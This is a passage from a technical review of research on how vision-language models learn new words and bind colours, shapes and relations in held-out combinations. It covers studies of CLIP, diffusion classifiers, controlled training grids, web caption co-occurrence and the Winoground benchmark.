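By the last step, people also rated novel things about two points lower than known ones, whereas the models' ratings hardly differed between the groups of objects. Tür and colleagues suggest that people think of a familiar category as having an underlying nature that survives changes in appearance, while models mostly go by visual similarity. A simpler possible explanation is that people have seen many kinds of chair, including broken ones, but only one example of a novel object, so they don't know how much others of its kind might vary.

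Qwen2-VL also rated 1,000 pairs of completely different objects, to test whether models agree with everything. Its most common rating was 3, a mild disagreement, but it gave a 6 to about 30% of the pairs, usually when the second object was novel. The people in the main study each saw five unrelated pairs as an attention check, and all of them rejected the name every time. At least for Qwen2-VL, some of the excess tendency to accept a new name comes from a general readiness to agree rather than from a broad interpretation of the word.

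Some models' judgements of a new name also didn't match their use of it. GPT-4o mini's ratings were closest to people's, but they correlated at only 0.29 with how often it wrote the new name, compared with 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how far the strongest current models extend a new name.

### Learning a word or copying it

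A model can copy a new name such as "dax" from the prompt without connecting it to any object. If the prompt contains only one new name, a model that always repeats it will get a perfect score. With two new names, a model that picks one at random will still be right half the time, so Frozen's 58.9% is only 8.9 percentage points above chance.

Shuffling the labels in the examples can help detect simple copying, because the prompt keeps the same words and images but no longer pairs them correctly. Shabtay and colleagues did this with four examples from the TrueMICL tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 30.9 points before training on MIME and 52.3 points after. Even before that training, the model was therefore using the links between images and labels to some extent.

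As another control, Tür and colleagues compared the probabilities that the three models with public weights gave to the nonsense word and the ordinary name as the last caption. They argue that a mere tendency to continue the prompt would favour both equally. That isn't quite convincing, because the nonsense word has already appeared in the prompt and the ordinary name usually hasn't. The difference between known and novel things is better evidence, since a model that only copied would use the new name equally often for both.

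A model could also copy the label of the example most similar to the last picture. This does require the images, and Hill's agent works in much the same way. But it is a narrow kind of word learning, because someone who knows a word can also use it in new sentences, as the agent did with "Put the dax in the box" and Frozen occasionally did in Fast-VQA.

If the object is familiar, a model can succeed even in new sentences by treating the new word as a synonym. For example, a model that recognises a "dax" as a dog can answer the question using what it knows about dogs. NVRD rules this out by using novel objects, but its tasks require only names and ratings. In a more demanding test, the model would be given a novel object's name and then answer questions about the object in other scenes.

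In *World-to-Words*, Ma, Pan and Chai (2023) studied a more lasting kind of learning, in which a model stores new names in its weights. They used captioned photographs in which people had marked the object each phrase refers to. Their model, OctoBERT, learned to fill in a missing word and draw a box around the thing it describes. They removed every caption containing any of 31 chosen words, such as "elephant", "pizza" and "circular", along with its photograph.

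Before it had learned these words, OctoBERT could often find the right object but not name it. When "elephant" was hidden in a caption about three men sitting on one, it located the elephant but wrote "animal". Across the 31 words, it located the object correctly 61.3% of the time, close to the 66.8% for familiar words, but its first guess at the missing word was right only 4.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for familiar words. The picture and the rest of the sentence were apparently enough to show which object a word referred to, as they often are for a child.

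The researchers then trained it further on at least eight captioned photographs per new word, this time without boxes. Their score combines the probability *P* of the right word with the overlap between the model's box and the correct one (the area they share, divided by the area they cover together):

score = −log(*P* × overlap)

In separate tests with one new word at a time, eight examples improved OctoBERT's score for "pizza" from 10.70 to 1.47 and for "circular" from 15.21 to 1.59 (lower is better). Familiar words averaged 1.79 before this extra training. A version that had not learned to link words to image regions during its original training reached only 2.21 for "pizza" and 2.25 for "circular". When OctoBERT learned all 31 new words together, it mostly kept its performance on familiar words.

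Ma and colleagues call this fast mapping, but it took more exposures than the children had and required updating the model's weights. The words were also new only as names for things in pictures, because the part of OctoBERT that processes text had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary writing, in which words like "pizza" are common.

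## CLIP and held-out combinations in rendered scenes

A photograph labelled "sliced apple" can test whether a model recognises a new attribute-object pair, but not whether it matches "sliced" to the right one of two objects. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) tested the two abilities separately, using pictures of coloured blocks like those in CLEVR. The best systems of 2026 for labelling new attribute-object pairs are still built on CLIP, which dates from 2021.

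### Three sets of pictures

The pictures show one object, two objects that differ in colour and shape, or two shapes in a spatial relation. The model chooses from five captions, so guessing would score 20%. Here is an example of each:

| Picture | Right caption | Wrong captions |
|---|---|---|
| a blue cube | blue cube | yellow sphere, grey cube, purple cylinder, cyan cylinder |
| a yellow sphere and a red cube | yellow sphere | yellow cube, red sphere, blue cube, purple cylinder |
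| a cylinder to the left of a cube | cylinder left of cube | cylinder right of cube, cube left of cylinder, cylinder left of sphere, sphere left of cube |

In the second row, "yellow cube" and "red sphere" are foils that pair the color of one object with the shape of the other. In the third, the first two wrong captions describe the opposite arrangement, and the other two mention a shape that isn't in the scene.

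Training includes 14 of the 24 colour-shape pairs, and two more are used for tuning. The test uses the other eight, such as red cubes and blue cylinders, which are the same eight that CoGenT withholds. The held-out relation is a cylinder in front of a cube, which is the same as a cube behind a cylinder.

### Why one object is a weak test

A model could always pick the right caption just by listing the words that apply to the picture and choosing the caption with the most words on the list. For the blue cube, "blue cube" would get two points, "grey cube" one and the other captions none, even if the model had never seen a blue cube.

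Liu and Cao (2025), in *Independent Density Estimation for Compositional Generalization*, built a model that works much like this. It learns which properties of an object each word predicts, so "red" predicts the colour but not the shape. It scored 100% on held-out combinations from two simulated environments, while a small CLIP-like network scored 69% and 58%. However, the model received each object as a short list of numbers with its properties already separated, and it only had to handle one object at a time.

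With two objects, a list of words is no longer enough to identify the right caption. For the yellow sphere and red cube, both words in "yellow sphere", "yellow cube" and "red sphere" match the picture, so the model has to pick one of the three at random. The relational pictures cause the same problem. The shapes rule out two of the captions, but one object is on the left and the other is on the right, so both "left" and "right" apply. A model that recognises everything in the picture but doesn't bind properties or positions to objects should therefore score about 33% on either test.

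### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

Without fine-tuning, CLIP scored 92.4% on held-out pairs with one object and 31.4% with two. The two-object score is closer to the 33% expected if CLIP treated the caption as a list of words than it is to chance, although Lewis and colleagues call it close to chance. CLIP got either the colour or the shape right in 98% of its errors, which also fits the list-of-words explanation.

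Fine-tuning CLIP on the 14 training pairs made it worse at binding held-out pairs. In scenes with two objects, its accuracy rose from 27.0% to 86.9% on the training pairs but fell from 31.4% to 0.25% on the held-out pairs.

Pearson and colleagues suggest that this score is so low because held-out pairs appear in training only as wrong answers, so the model learns to reject them. For example, if a training picture shows a red sphere and a blue cube and the correct caption is "red sphere", the foils are "blue sphere" and "red cube", even though red cubes are held out. When they fine-tuned CLIP with correct captions only, on their own version of the test, it scored 23.4% on held-out pairs. This is much better than 0.25%, but below the 34.3% that CLIP scored on their test before fine-tuning.

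In scenes with one object, fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on held-out pairs from 92.4% to 78.5%, perhaps because it made the model favour familiar labels. CSP, which learns new word vectors but leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged, scored 88.7%. Its accuracy rose to 96.3% when the researchers lowered the scores of all familiar pairs by a fixed amount. This correction didn't help in scenes with two objects.

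CLIP scored 26.8% on the relations used for training and 0% on the held-out one. The 0% is less informative than it looks, because the test contains only one arrangement. CLIP's errors were split exactly evenly between the two captions that describe the opposite arrangement, which would happen if it chose the same wrong caption, such as "cylinder behind cube", every time. The smaller of two versions of BLIP, another image-text model, scored 0% and the larger scored 40.3%, so a preference for a particular wording may change the score a lot.

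### Combining word vectors by a fixed rule

Lewis and colleagues also tested whether a more explicit way of combining words would help. They kept CLIP's image vectors but replaced its text encoder with a simple rule, then trained the word vectors to match the images. They compared five rules:

- **Adding:** the vector for "red cube" is **red** + **cube**.
- **Multiplying:** each entry of **red** is multiplied by the matching entry of **cube**.
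- **Convolution:** each entry of the result mixes all the entries of both vectors, *c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*b*ᵢ₋ⱼ, with the positions wrapping around at the end. The symbol for this is ⊛.
- **Matrix:** "red" is a matrix that transforms the vector for "cube".
- **Role binding:** each word is combined with a vector for its role, and the results are added, as in **red** ⊛ **adjective** + **cube** ⊛ **noun**.

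The table shows the accuracy of each model on training and held-out combinations:

| Model | One object, held out | Two objects, training | Two objects, held out | Relations, training | Relations, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92.4% | 27.0% | 31.4% | 26.8% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 78.5% | 86.9% | 0.3% | 49.6% | 0.0% |
| CSP | 88.7% | 37.6% | 11.2% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| adding | 85.2% | 32.5% | 21.4% | 25.4% | 25.5% |
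| multiplying | 5.4% | 86.7% | 0.1% | 25.7% | 25.8% |
| convolution | 4.1% | 46.3% | 0.3% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| matrix | 0.9% | 99.4% | 0.1% | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| role binding | 80.6% | 25.2% | 20.4% | 25.2% | 22.8% |

Adding and role binding did well with one object, but with two they couldn't even learn the training pairs. This follows from how they score captions. Training scores a caption by the dot product of its vector with the image vector. Under both rules, this score is the sum of one number for the colour and one for the shape, so for any picture:

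score(red cube) + score(yellow sphere) = score(red sphere) + score(yellow cube)

If a picture shows a red cube and a yellow sphere, both captions on the left should score higher than both on the right. But that would make the left side larger, which is impossible because the two sides are equal. At most one of the two true captions can score higher than both foils, however good the image vector is. The same argument applies to role binding with relations. Lewis and colleagues were surprised by the model's poor result there and suspected that it had too few parameters, but a larger model would have the same limit.

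The matrix rule doesn't have this limit. It scored 99.4% on the training pictures but failed on new pairs, even with one object. Its separate matrix for each colour may give it enough freedom to fit each training pair individually. Because the image vectors were fixed, the high training score suggests that they do contain information about which colour belongs to which shape.

### Information that CLIP has but doesn't match

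In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether CLIP could match a CLEVR scene to the right caption rather than one with the colours swapped. It was right 56% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They then trained simple classifiers to read the colour of a particular shape from CLIP's vectors. On pairs held out of training, the classifiers were 96% accurate with image vectors and 100% accurate with text vectors.

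The baseline should be higher than the roughly 12% expected from random guessing among eight colours, because encoders deliberately trained to ignore binding still allowed 66% accuracy from images and 85% from text. CLIP's vectors clearly did better than that, so they contain the binding information, but comparing the image and text vectors by similarity fails to use it.

Uselis and colleagues offer an explanation. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of the objects' properties. For new objects, the predicted vectors usually showed the right colours and shapes, but the predicted image vectors showed the right combinations at most 20% of the time. CLIP therefore seems to represent many combinations individually rather than by a general rule. Without a shared rule, the image and text encoders are unlikely to represent a new combination in matching ways.

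### A diffusion model as a classifier

Pearson and colleagues compared CLIP with two models that don't reduce the picture to a single vector before comparing it with the caption. One is Diffusion Classifier, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise. In training, it receives a picture with random noise added, along with a caption, and has to predict the noise. The right caption makes this easier because it describes what is under the noise. The same ability can be used to choose a caption:

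1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. For each caption, have the model predict the noise.
3. Measure the squared error, ‖actual noise − predicted noise‖².
4. Repeat this with different noise and choose the caption with the lowest average error.

Pearson and colleagues used 200 noise samples. The error covers the whole picture, so a caption that gives an object the wrong colour should in principle increase it.

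### Why reading image and text together may help

The other model, ViLT, processes small image patches and the caption's words in the same transformer. The representation of each word can use information from every patch, so the model can compare "yellow" with the patches that show the cube. CLIP summarises the image without using the caption, so it can't tailor the summary to the details the caption mentions.

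Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, provide indirect support for this explanation. They measured how much a representation *Z* reduces uncertainty about which objects *O* are in a scene:

binding information = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the image encoders tested, the summary vector contained less than half of the binding information, whereas the full set of patch vectors contained almost all of it. The tests included scenes in which objects share properties, which are harder than scenes with two blocks of different colours and shapes. That difference in difficulty may be why simple classifiers could read so much from CLIP's single vectors.

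### Results with one and two objects

The 2025 test adds cones, which gives 32 pairs of colour and shape. For one object, the model chooses from all 32 labels. With two objects, only the generalised test includes foils. These are the scores on held-out combinations before and after fine-tuning:

| Test | CLIP | ViLT | Diffusion Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| one object | 87.4% → 91.2% | 44.9% → 77.2% | 60.0% → 99.5% |
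| two objects, zero-shot | 69.5% → 80.2% | 66.8% → 99.3% | 58.3% → 72.8% |
| two objects, generalised | 34.3% → 23.4% | 29.1% → 83.5% | 39.3% → 73.0% |
| relations, zero-shot | 68.0% → 94.1% | 64.7% → 65.0% | 65.3% → 87.2% |
| relations, generalised | 25.0% → 34.8% | 26.5% → 25.5% | 24.5% → 38.3% |

The diffusion model generalised best with one object, where ViLT often made mistakes such as labelling a cyan cone as blue. With two objects, ViLT did far better than the other models. Pearson and colleagues suggest that ViLT benefited from having fewer labels to choose from, but this can't explain its lead over CLIP, which had the same options. New pairs were still harder for ViLT than familiar ones, on which its accuracy was 99.9%. In almost all of its errors on the generalised test, it chose a foil.

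The diffusion model was more accurate on new pairs (73.0%) than on familiar ones (51.9%). The researchers think this is because the model often confuses yellow and brown, which are less common among the held-out labels. The gap between familiar and new pairs therefore depends partly on which colours are in each group.

### Left and right

All three models failed the generalised relational test. The high zero-shot scores of CLIP and the diffusion model are weak evidence that they understood relations, because without foils a model can often answer correctly just by recognising the shapes. With foils, their scores fell to 34.8% and 38.3%, close to the 33% expected from a model that recognises the shapes and guesses the arrangement.

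But the models failed in different ways. CLIP learned the familiar arrangements fairly well, scoring 72.2%, but failed to generalise. The diffusion model scored only 34.7% on familiar arrangements and ViLT 22.5%, so they had not learned left and right from this training. After fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion drew a cylinder on the left, where it had seen it in training, whether the prompt asked for it to the left or to the right of a cone.

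*Quantum Models with Multi-Stage Training for Compositional Concept Generalization* (Abbaszadeh, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same relational pictures with two captions each, such as "cube left cone" and "cube right cone". A version of CLIP with a fine-tuned text encoder scored 75.9% in training and 50.0%, which is chance level, on held-out arrangements. The paper's own models are quantum circuits, simulated on ordinary computers, that combine word meanings according to grammar. They first learn the shapes from pictures of single objects, then keep these fixed while learning "left" and "right".

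The best circuit that used CLIP's image vectors scored 72.3% with only 426 adjustable parameters. The researchers built its input from the average vectors of pictures showing each shape alone, rather than from the vector of the two-object picture. The order of the shapes apparently indicated which was on the left, since the averages don't contain that information. When the circuits received the vector of the actual picture, the best score was 55.3%. The 72.3% result supports learning shapes before relations, but it doesn't show that the model can detect a relation in an image.

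### What a small grid can establish

Simple pictures make failures easier to interpret. CLIP recognised single blocks well, so clutter and unfamiliar objects can't explain why it failed with two blocks. The foils also let researchers tell whether an error comes from poor recognition or poor binding, which is much harder with ordinary photographs.

These tests have so few combinations that a score can depend heavily on which ones are held out. Abbaszadeh and colleagues' version of CLIP scored 50.0% on one set of held-out arrangements and 11.1% on another. In Pearson and colleagues' generalised relational test, which had only 440 training pictures, CLIP's accuracy on new arrangements had a standard deviation of 16 points across three runs. Small differences between models on these tests therefore mean little, unlike ViLT's 60-point lead over CLIP with two objects.

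A small grid may also make generalisation harder to learn. Uselis and colleagues trained dual encoders from scratch and found that, with 400 possible objects, the models had to see about half of them before they could bind colours and shapes in new ones. With 2,500 or more possible objects, about 30% was enough. So CLIP's failure after fine-tuning on 14 pairs doesn't show that dual encoders in general can't bind new combinations.

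## Many images or many combinations: training on controlled grids

A training set can grow by adding more pictures of the same combinations or by adding new combinations. Web datasets usually grow in both ways at once, so it is hard to tell which matters. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the two separately in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* Their models are image classifiers that receive no text, so the experiments test only the visual half of grounded language learning. They are still relevant to vision-language models, because a model can hardly name a purple cube correctly if its image encoder can't represent one.

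### The grid

Each experiment uses two properties, such as colour and shape, with *n* values each. Every value appears in exactly *k* training combinations, so training covers *n* × *k* of the *n*² cells. This is the grid for *n* = 4 and *k* = 2:

| | circle | square | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | training | training | held out | held out |
| blue | held out | training | training | held out |
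| green | held out | held out | training | training |
| yellow | training | held out | held out | training |

The training cells shift one step to the right with each row, wrapping around to the first column in the last row. Each colour therefore appears with two shapes in training, and each shape with two colours. Other properties, such as position, vary freely within each cell.

The pictures include coloured digits, abstract sprites, rendered 3D shapes and animals against different backgrounds. The main classifier, a standard network (ResNet-50), starts from random weights and predicts both properties of each picture.

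The researchers deliberately favoured the models. They used one main object per picture, chose values that were as far apart as possible, and kept whichever version of the network scored best on the test itself. This last step is normally forbidden because it inflates scores, so the failures are more convincing and the successes are best read as upper limits.

### More images or more combinations

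With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, the classifiers were nearly perfect on familiar combinations. On new ones, their accuracy at naming coloured digits fell by about 78 points, to below the 33% expected from guessing. Each colour was never paired with one of the digits in training, so the colour was evidence against the right answer, as in CoGenT. Accuracy on other properties fell much less, by only 3 points for the orientation of the abstract sprites.

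One test of whether more images help used *n* = 3 and *k* = 1 and increased the number of images fourfold, up to 120,000 on some datasets. Accuracy on new combinations stayed 60–80 points below accuracy on familiar ones. But this test is unfair because with *k* = 1 each colour has a single shape, so a network that looks only at colour can name both properties correctly in training, however many images it gets. A better test used photographs of real objects with *k* = 2, and extra images didn't help either.

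More combinations did help. The table gives accuracy on new combinations for ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer, also trained from scratch:

| Pictures | Combinations per value | Training images | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 60,000 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| abstract sprites | 13 of 14 | 60,000 | 80.1% | 66.0% |
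| abstract sprites | 13 of 14 | 120,000 | not given | 57.3% |

On the digits, doubling the number of combinations halved the number of images of each, but ResNet-50's accuracy still rose by 29 points. On the sprites, the transformer did worse when trained on twice as many images.

Accuracy also improved when *n* grew and *k* stayed the same. This is more surprising, because two combinations per value cover half of a 4 × 4 grid but only a fifth of a 10 × 10 one. A likely reason is that a larger grid has more training cells, which makes it harder to learn each one separately.

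Image generators behave similarly. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models to draw objects with a given colour and shape. When the total number of images was fixed, covering more combinations improved the drawings of held-out combinations, while more images per combination gave no consistent gain. With about 15,000 images, the models drew roughly 40% of held-out combinations correctly when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, 59–100% with four colours per shape, and 100% with six or more. In SQOOP, the number of different objects each object was paired with also mattered.

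Training on more combinations didn't help with some pairs of properties. When the models had to draw a given number of a given shape, they got the shape right only 10% of the time, even after training on three quarters of the grid. Most of these drawings showed objects that touched, which the scoring program counted as one object.

### Representations that add up

To explain the benefit of more combinations, Uselis and colleagues studied the vectors that their classifiers compute for each picture. A representation is linearly factored if the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector for each value:

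**f**(red square) = **u**(red) + **u**(square)

It follows that one combination can be calculated from three others:

red square = red circle + blue square − blue circle

"Blue" and "circle" each appear once with a plus and once with a minus on the right-hand side, so they cancel and leave "red" and "square". In an invented example, the vector for a red circle is (3, 2), for a blue square (1, 5) and for a blue circle (1, 2). The vector for a red square must then be (3 + 1 − 1, 2 + 5 − 2) = (3, 5).

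Real vectors fit this pattern only approximately. The researchers measured the fit with *R*², which is 1 if the sums are exact and 0 if they predict no better than the average vector of all the pictures. They also trained a new classifier on the vectors, this time using all the combinations. If the new classifier succeeds where the original one failed, the vectors contain the right information, but the original classifier can't use it for new combinations.

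As the share of combinations in training grew, the features went through three stages:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of the new classifier | Accuracy of the original classifier on new combinations | Do the vectors add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| under about 10% | below 80% | close to guessing | no |
| about 10–75% | reaches 100% at around 25% | mostly 60–80% | partly |
| over about 75% | 100% | above 90% on most datasets | yes (*R*² above 0.8) |

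In the first stage, the network relies on shortcuts. In the second, it recognises both colour and shape, but may represent red differently on a square than on a circle. In the third, red changes the vector in much the same way whatever the shape. Accuracy and *R*² rise together as combinations are added, so these results alone don't prove that the additive structure causes the better generalisation.

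### When two combinations per value are enough

The researchers also proved a theorem about how little training data an additive representation requires. It has four conditions:

- The vectors add up exactly.
- The *n* colour vectors and *n* shape vectors together span 2*n* − 1 dimensions, so they are almost completely independent of one another.
- Every training combination has the same number of images, and the other properties vary evenly within each.
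- The training cells follow the pattern in the grid above.

Under these conditions, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier that gets all the remaining combinations right. With ten colours and ten shapes, training on 20 combinations would be enough to get the other 80 right.

The proof averages the images in each training cell, which gives 2*n* known sums of 2*n* unknown vectors, and then solves for the unknowns. In the grid above, the blue circle doesn't appear in training, but its vector can be calculated as blue square + red circle − red square, which all appear in training. On a larger grid, the calculation may need more cells.

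The equations leave one choice open, because adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every shape changes none of the sums. This is harmless, since it doesn't change the sums for unseen combinations either, but it shows why the training cells have to link up. Suppose training had all four combinations of red and blue with circle and square, and all four of green and yellow with triangle and star. Every value would still have two partners, but one could now add a vector to red and blue only and subtract it from circle and square only. All eight training sums would stay the same while the predicted vector for a red triangle changed, so no amount of such data could determine that prediction.

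The theorem assumes that the additive vectors already exist and gives the amount of data a classifier needs to read them. The networks in the experiments also had to learn the vectors, so the fact that they needed about 75% of the grid does not contradict the theorem.

### Probing CLIP and DINO

If large pre-trained encoders already had additive vectors, they would need few examples of any new grid. Uselis and colleagues tested this with CLIP and with DINO, a family of encoders from Meta that learn from images without captions. They calculated a vector for each value from two combinations, as in the theorem, and used these vectors to classify the remaining combinations. On every dataset, the best model classified at least one property with over 90% accuracy, but no model was close to perfect on every property. CLIP was best at colours, and DINOv2 was best at properties such as shape, size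 and orientation.

They also trained small neural networks to read the properties from the encoders' vectors. This is how accurate they were on new combinations of the abstract sprites:

| Encoder | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| DINO (ResNet-50) | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| CLIP | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| classifier trained on ImageNet | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |

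Even with a good encoder, learning to read its output reliably required a wide range of combinations. Training on captions gave CLIP no advantage over DINO on these shapes.

The same team later proved that additive vectors are necessary as well as useful when each property has two values and a linear classifier meets two conditions (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*). The classifier must get every combination right after training on any permitted selection of them, and it must give the same probabilities whichever selection it was trained on. Under these conditions, the directions for different properties must also be at right angles, so that a change of colour doesn't look like a change of shape. The second condition is strict, and the researchers call it an idealisation, so a real model could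 generalise well without meeting it.

They measured CLIP, a similar model called SigLIP, and DINO up to its third version. *R*² was about 0.4–0.6, compared with 0.12–0.42 for a random baseline. Encoders with a higher *R*² also did better on unseen combinations. They also found that properties such as size usually occupy four dimensions or fewer. The theorem's condition of almost complete independence would therefore fail for a property like size when it has many values, although according to the 2025 paper the condition often holds.

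Additive vectors help with one object but not with two, because a plain sum is a "bag of concepts" that doesn't record which colour belongs to which object. A model could therefore pass every test on these grids and still be unable to bind colours to objects.

### Sparse combinations on the web

Nobody chooses which combinations a web dataset contains. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in the captions of LAION-400M and found that most possible pairs never appear, even when both words are common. "Tiny seat" and "melted apple", for example, are rare or missing. Some missing pairs, such as "liquid bed", don't matter because nobody needs to recognise them. Captions also leave out much of what the images show, so the images probably cover more combinations than the captions do.

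Wiedemer and colleagues, who found that CLIP copes about as well with new sets of objects as with familiar ones, give reason for optimism about these gaps. They could predict its success from how often each object had appeared in training, using the geometric mean of the frequencies:

average frequency = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If one object appeared a million times and another 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, whereas the ordinary average is over 500,000. The rare object lowers the geometric mean sharply, which fits the idea that a model has to recognise every object to find the right picture. CLIP's success rose steadily with the geometric mean for both new and familiar combinations. The researchers conclude that CLIP learns objects independently of the other objects they usually appear with, and that adding examples of rare objects would help most.

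Their definition of "new" is fairly weak, though. A photograph of a dog, a kite and a bench counts as new if the three never appeared together, even if each pair did. The test was also lenient, because CLIP passed if the right picture was among its first ten choices.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that an object's usual company does matter. They measured how strongly two words are associated in LAION-400M's captions with pointwise mutual information:

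PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ]

This is zero if the words occur together as often as expected by chance and negative if they do so less often. Dividing by the separate probabilities removes the effect of how common each word is.

One study tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M by having it name one of the two things in each of 200,000 generated pictures. The model was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of pairs with the strongest association than on the 5% with the weakest. Because the image generator may have drawn unusual pairs badly, the study also tested real photographs with small pictures of other things pasted in, and found a gap of 10 points. Training CLIP on photographs edited this way reduced that gap to 1 point, but barely changed the gap on the generated pictures.

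The two studies are compatible. CLIP can recognise familiar objects in new combinations, but less reliably than in their usual ones. Wiedemer and colleagues used ordinary photographs, in which the objects belong together in some way even if the exact combination is new. Qu and Xie included much stranger pairs, such as a muffin on a rifle.

Qu and Xie found a similar gap of 15 points in LLaVA-1.5, an early generative vision-language model built on CLIP, when it answered open questions about photographs. They attribute the gap to CLIP. However, they measured the association between words from both the question and the answer, and a strongly associated answer is easier to guess without the picture.

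Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled the combinations by training CLIP models from scratch. Their grid combined types of object with styles of picture, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. These are the results for sketches of objects that the models had seen only in other styles:

| Training data | Accuracy |
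|---|---|
| almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| photographs and sketches of other objects | 19.2% |
| many styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| many styles and sketches of other objects | 28.1% |
| the same, plus sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

A variety of styles helped a great deal, but a large gap to the last row remained. Adding sketches of other objects made the models slightly worse, perhaps because they learned that a sketch always shows one of those objects. Replacing these sketches with ones of objects that were not among the possible answers raised accuracy from 28.1% to 36.9%. Part of this gain may come from removing tempting wrong answers.

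### One vector for each object

Another way to cope with missing combinations is to change how a model represents a scene. In Kapl and colleagues' experiments, DINOv2 divides an image into patches and produces 256 vectors, none reserved for a particular object. An object-centred model compresses these vectors into a few "slots", here seven, and learns to rebuild the original vectors from the slots. Ideally, each slot describes one object, which should keep that object's properties together.

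Kapl and colleagues compared the two while reducing the variety of objects in training. They always used 40,000 images and tested the models on questions about scenes made from a held-out fifth of the possible objects. These are the results for CLEVRTex, a version of CLEVR with detailed textures, using a small and a larger network to answer the questions:

| Share of objects in training | DINOv2, small network | Object-centred, small network | DINOv2, larger network | Object-centred, larger network |
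|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| 40% | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Slots helped most with the small network. With the larger one, ordinary features were better when training was varied, and the advantage of slots almost disappeared at 20%. On two other simulated worlds, slots never added more than 1.6 points. The object-centred models had extra training on images from each simulated world, which may explain some of their lead.

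Slots did not solve the problem of missing combinations. Even the oracle, which receives the true properties of every object, fell from almost 100% to under 80% on CLEVRTex as training covered a smaller share of objects. Variety also mattered more than the number of images here. Nearly all models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the most varied training set as with 40,000 from the next most varied.

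### What scale alone can do

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from the grid experiments. They trained simple networks on families of mathematical tasks in which each task combines a few modules from a larger set, such as three out of 16. The network received an input and a description of the modules to use. Large enough networks trained on enough tasks performed nearly perfectly on held-out tasks. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

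They offer a reason why size might favour generalising over memorising. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of modules in each task, so memorising them all soon becomes impractical. But they prove that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules available.

Much of the disagreement arises because "more data" can mean more examples of the same combinations or more combinations. Redhardt and colleagues gave their networks a constant supply of fresh examples of every training task, so in their experiments more data meant more tasks. This corresponds to filling more cells of the grid, which helped in the other experiments too. They also found that if one group of modules never appears with the others in the training tasks, the network fails to combine them.

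The evidence on model size conflicts. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks consistently generalised better when trained on enough tasks. Qu and Xie compared four sizes of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, and the gap between common and unusual pairs shrank only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. Those models all learned from the same sparse captions, which may not have been varied enough for the larger models to benefit from their size.

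It is also unclear whether web data are varied enough. The classifiers trained from scratch needed to see about three quarters of the combinations in a small grid, and LAION-400M would not cover that share of the possible combinations of its words. But the dual encoders that learned to bind colours and shapes needed a smaller share as the grid grew, and Redhardt and colleagues saw the same trend in their tasks. If the trend continues to the scale of ordinary language, sparse data could be enough. A direct test would add new combinations to a web-sized dataset while keeping the number of images fixed. The closest experiment, by Kempf and colleagues, used far smaller datasets and varied only style and type of object.

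## Matching captions to images that differ in one detail

A model can name the colour and shape of a new object correctly and still mix up the colours when a picture contains two objects. Several widely used tests measure this binding of properties to objects with photographs or realistic pictures. The model has to match captions to images when the captions, and sometimes the images, are nearly the same. Researchers often describe these as tests of compositional reasoning, but they don't withhold any combinations from training, so a model that can tell two arrangements apart may have seen both before.

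### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 handmade puzzles. Each has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The task is to match each caption to the photograph it fits better. A model that ignores word order can't solve the puzzles because it can't tell the two captions apart.

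The model scores how well each caption fits each photograph, which gives four numbers per puzzle. Here is an invented example:

| | Photograph of a mug in grass | Photograph of grass in a mug |
|---|---|---|
| "a mug in some grass" | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| "some grass in a mug" | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Thrush and colleagues use three measures:

- **Text score:** for each photograph, the right caption must score higher than the wrong one. The model fails here because it prefers "a mug in some grass" for both photographs.
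- **Image score:** for each caption, the right photograph must score higher than the wrong one. The model passes, since 0.32 is more than 0.30 and 0.27 is more than 0.26.
- **Group score:** the model must pass both of these tests, so it fails this puzzle.

For comparison, crowd workers saw one photograph and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. The share who said yes served as the score for that pair. The table shows people, CLIP and the models that did best on each measure:

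| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
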